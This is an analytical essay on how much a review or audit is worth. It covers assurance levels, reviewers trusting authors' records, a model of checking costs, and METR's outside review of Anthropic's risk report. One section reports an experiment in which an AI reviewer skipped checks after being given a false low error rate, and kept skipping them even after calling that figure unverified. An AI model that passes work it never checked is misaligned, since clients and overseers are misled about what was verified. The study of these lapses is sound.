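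Experimental results are mixed on whether readers notice the level of assurance. Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues (2023) tested 436 American nonprofessional investors, and the level affected their judgements under only one of two report formats. *Assurance on CSR reports* surveyed 69 bank directors in Germany, who responded more strongly to reasonable than to limited assurance. Bank directors read such reports as part of their job, which may explain the difference.

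*Managing Expectations* (2025) compares MBA students, standing in for ordinary investors, with experienced auditors. The students could tell limited from reasonable assurance, but they adjusted their confidence too little by the auditors' standard.

Suppose reasonable assurance catches 80% of reports with a material error and limited assurance catches 30% (both figures are made up). If 30% of reports have such an error, the chance that a report with a clean conclusion has one is 8% with reasonable assurance and 23% with limited assurance. An investor who knows that limited assurance is weaker, but thinks it catches 60%, will put the second chance at 15% and be too confident in the report.

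The auditors may be wrong too. These experiments measured what people believed about each level, not how many errors each level catches, so we can't use them to work out how big the adjustment should be. The question will matter to more people as Australia phases in both levels for companies' climate reports, following a timetable described by AUASB (2025), the body that sets the country's auditing standards.

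### Trusting the author's record

Journal referees read a paper less closely when they trust its author. In the experiment with financial briefs mentioned earlier, Lijo tested what happens when a reviewer's trust is misplaced. The reviewers were AI systems, so the results aren't direct evidence about people.

Each brief gave three figures for each of three companies. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Its instructions were to count a lookup as three minutes and an error that reached the client as ten hours. With those values, a full check is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

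Lijo had the model review 40 drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The model looked something up for every draft when it was told the true rate, and it let no wrong figures through. When it was told the rate was only 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft on average and none at all in 29 of the 40 reviews. A wrong figure then reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs.

Twelve of the 40 drafts were wrong, and the reviewer's detection rate per document fell from 12 out of 12 to three out of 12. A client who had seen only the reviewer's perfect record would treat a pass as near proof that a draft was right. But if the reviewer raised no false alarms, nine of the 37 drafts that passed were wrong. That is 24%, not much less than the 30% before the review.

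The model could still recognise errors. It corrected a wrong figure whenever it opened a line that exposed it, and it missed errors only in figures it had never looked up. Warning the model helped little. In a further 40 reviews, Lijo told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs went out with errors.

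Lijo tested one AI model, with the costs written into its prompt. At a 3% error rate, those costs made skipping a full check the better choice, so the model behaved sensibly given the false information. Human reviewers are rarely told the costs, and may check out of habit or skip checks out of boredom. Lijo notes that consultants using AI have also worked faster and made more mistakes on a task the AI handled badly, but calls this a parallel rather than a replication.

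If a reviewer skips the check because the author has a good track record, the reviewer's approval gives no new evidence to readers who already know that record. They have presumably already lowered their estimate of the chance of a flaw because of it, and lowering that estimate again after the review counts the record twice.

In Lijo's model of checking, a checker loses more time by overrating an author than by underrating one. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, and errors are common enough to be worth looking for. A checker who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value loses 33.5 minutes per draft, counting the time later lost to errors that get through, while one who thinks it is ten times its true value loses seven minutes.

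### When checking costs too much

Reviewers may also skip checks because they have too much to check. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) presents an economic model in which AI makes papers easier to write but readers' time for checking stays fixed. Readers can ignore a paper, use it on trust, or check it and use it only if it is right. Their choice depends on the author's reputation, which Kuhle defines as the chance that a paper by that author is correct.

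Suppose a reader gains ten hours by using a correct result, loses 20 by using a wrong one, and needs two to check it. If a paper has less than a 20% chance of being correct, the expected gain is less than the two hours a check takes, so readers ignore the paper. If the chance is above 90%, the expected loss from skipping the check is less than two hours, so readers trust the paper without checking it.

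| Cost of a check | Readers ignore authors with a reputation below | Readers check authors between | Readers trust authors from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 10% and 95% | 95% |
| 2 hours | 20% | 20% and 90% | 90% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 50% and 75% | 75% |
| 6 hours 40 minutes or more | 67% | Nobody | 67% |

In the last row, readers can only trust a paper or ignore it. Checking a paper takes time the reader could have spent checking another, and the value of that time rises as papers multiply. If a field has 1,000 hours for checking and each check takes ten, it can check 100 papers, which is half of them when authors write 200 and 1% when they write 10,000. In Kuhle's model, the share of papers that anyone checks falls towards zero as writing becomes free.

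These readers aren't overconfident, because they know how reliable each author is and that nobody has checked. Other people who see the result may not know this. Kuhle notes that the model also describes a journal, which can reject a paper immediately, send it to referees or accept it on the author's reputation. A paper accepted on reputation looks the same in print as one that referees tested, so anyone who assumes it was fully refereed overestimates the chance that its errors were caught.

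Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022) in which referees judged the same paper. Of the referees who saw only the name of its Nobel prize-winning co-author, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the name of a junior co-author. This shows that reputation affects verdicts, but it doesn't show how carefully the referees checked.

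An AI summary of many papers can create false confidence if it counts papers whose authors copied an answer as if they had checked it themselves. Suppose careful papers on a question are right 80% of the time, all other papers copy their answer from one AI system, and the summary reports the majority view. If that AI is wrong, the correct papers are in the majority only while fewer than 37.5% of the papers are copies. Above that share, the summary reports a consensus for the wrong answer.

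Kuhle's paper is theoretical and includes no measurements of how readers behave. It assumes that a check always finds the error, though Kuhle says that even with imperfect checks, readers check a narrower range of authors as time becomes scarcer. But if AI reduces the time needed for a check by a larger proportion than the effort of writing, readers will check more authors. That may already be happening for machine-checked proofs.

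### An outside review of an AI developer's risk report

AI developers have begun to let outsiders review their published arguments that a model is safe. One example is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and the section it reviewed argues that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

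The review began on 6 March 2026 and METR delivered it on 27 April, just over seven weeks later. METR says a small team took part but doesn't say how many hours they worked, so the total could be anything from a few days' work to several hundred hours.

METR gives more detail about its access. Anthropic gave the team a nonpublic supplement that included an internal review, some monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey, and staff answered questions in a shared chat channel. Anthropic had followed up with five people whose first survey answers were more worrying, but METR saw only summaries of those exchanges.

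METR's review had substantial stated limits. It did not cover the risk report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. METR also lacked the expertise to investigate deeply whether AI research is a good early indicator for other dangerous fields. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but judged that the evidence in the risk report wasn't enough to show this. Its agreement relied substantially on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use. Someone who heard only that METR agreed could easily assume that it had found Anthropic's argument sufficient.

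### When a short review is worth having

A short review can still add information, especially if the reviewer checks the steps most likely to be wrong. In the earlier 30-step argument, five steps each have a 5% chance of being wrong and the other 25 each have a 0.2% chance, so the chance of at least one wrong step is 26%. If a reviewer thoroughly tests only the five risky steps and finds them sound, that chance falls to 5%. Testing five of the other steps instead leaves it at about 26%.

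Lijo's experiment suggests that a reviewer can sometimes find the right place to look. In a separate test, Lijo gave the AI reviewer a fixed number of lookups for drafts that each contained one wrong figure. It caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A single random lookup would have found the faulty line 15% of the time. The prompt set each lookup at three minutes, so the first three minutes of checking caught about a third of the errors and the last 18 caught about half. These percentages are rough because only 25 drafts were tested at each number of lookups. When the model could choose how much to check, it almost always checked everything or nothing.

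Knowing the field helps too. Practised scientists found far more of the discrepancies in trial reports than other readers did in about the same time. Anthropic's argument relied mainly on the survey, in which 16 employees estimated whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR had run randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers, so it doubted that people judge such effects well. In one trial, according to Lijo, developers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. A reviewer without that background might have accepted the survey. But METR's review had no seeded errors, so we don't know what else the team missed.

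Authors may also be more careful when they expect a review. The best evidence comes from a field experiment on dishonesty, so it may not apply to honest mistakes. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages and told some villages in advance that government auditors would certainly examine their project. The prospect of a certain audit, rather than the usual 4% chance of one, reduced the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points.

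This presumably works only if authors expect the reviewer to look. BAE Systems knew that its customer and an independent adviser would have to sign off the Nimrod safety case, but Haddon-Cave still found that the company rushed the work and cut corners. Authors may also improve a text after a review. METR dropped two objections from an update to its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the risk report. One was that Anthropic had counted a survey respondent as saying no when that person had never directly answered the question. Corrections like this are a benefit of checking itself, and don't show that Anthropic took more care beforehand.

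### What a review should disclose

Readers who know what a reviewer did can estimate the detection rate with less guesswork. The table shows what a reviewer might disclose after spending two hours on the 10,000-word report. It assumes someone has already collected the sources, and allows three minutes per citation, two per calculation and five per step.

| What to disclose | Example | What a reader can work out |
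|---|---|---|
| Hours | One person, 2 hours, including 42 minutes of reading | 78 minutes went into checking |
| Parts checked | 6 of the 30 steps; no search for missing studies | With a 1% chance of error per step, there is a 21% chance that at least one of the other 24 is wrong |
| Sources opened | 8 of the 40, including the five that the conclusion depends on | At the error rate in medical journals, about five of the other 32 citations misreport their source |
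| Calculations redone | 12 of the 20, using figures printed in the report | The other eight are untested, and the printed figures may be wrong |

The number of hours is the least informative item on its own, because a reviewer can spend two hours correcting grammar. The list of sources is probably the most informative. QinetiQ signed without having read any of the BAE Systems reports, and a required list of sources would have shown this.

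Reviewers should also explain how they chose what to check. Checking eight of 40 citations at random gives evidence about the other 32, while checking the eight most important gives more evidence about the conclusion and less about the remaining citations. Reviewers should state what they took on trust because of the author's record, whether they lacked access or expertise, and whether the author could block publication. If anyone has measured how often they catch errors in similar texts, they should include that rate.

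Disclosure takes time, and a reviewer who did little has a reason to resist it. It can also become more paperwork of the kind Haddon-Cave complained about if reviewers fill in the form as carelessly as they read the report. Reviewers can make careless disclosure harder by recording the passage in each source that supports the claim. Annotators needed 31 seconds per claim when the passage was in front of them, so at that rate a second person could confirm all eight citations in about four minutes.
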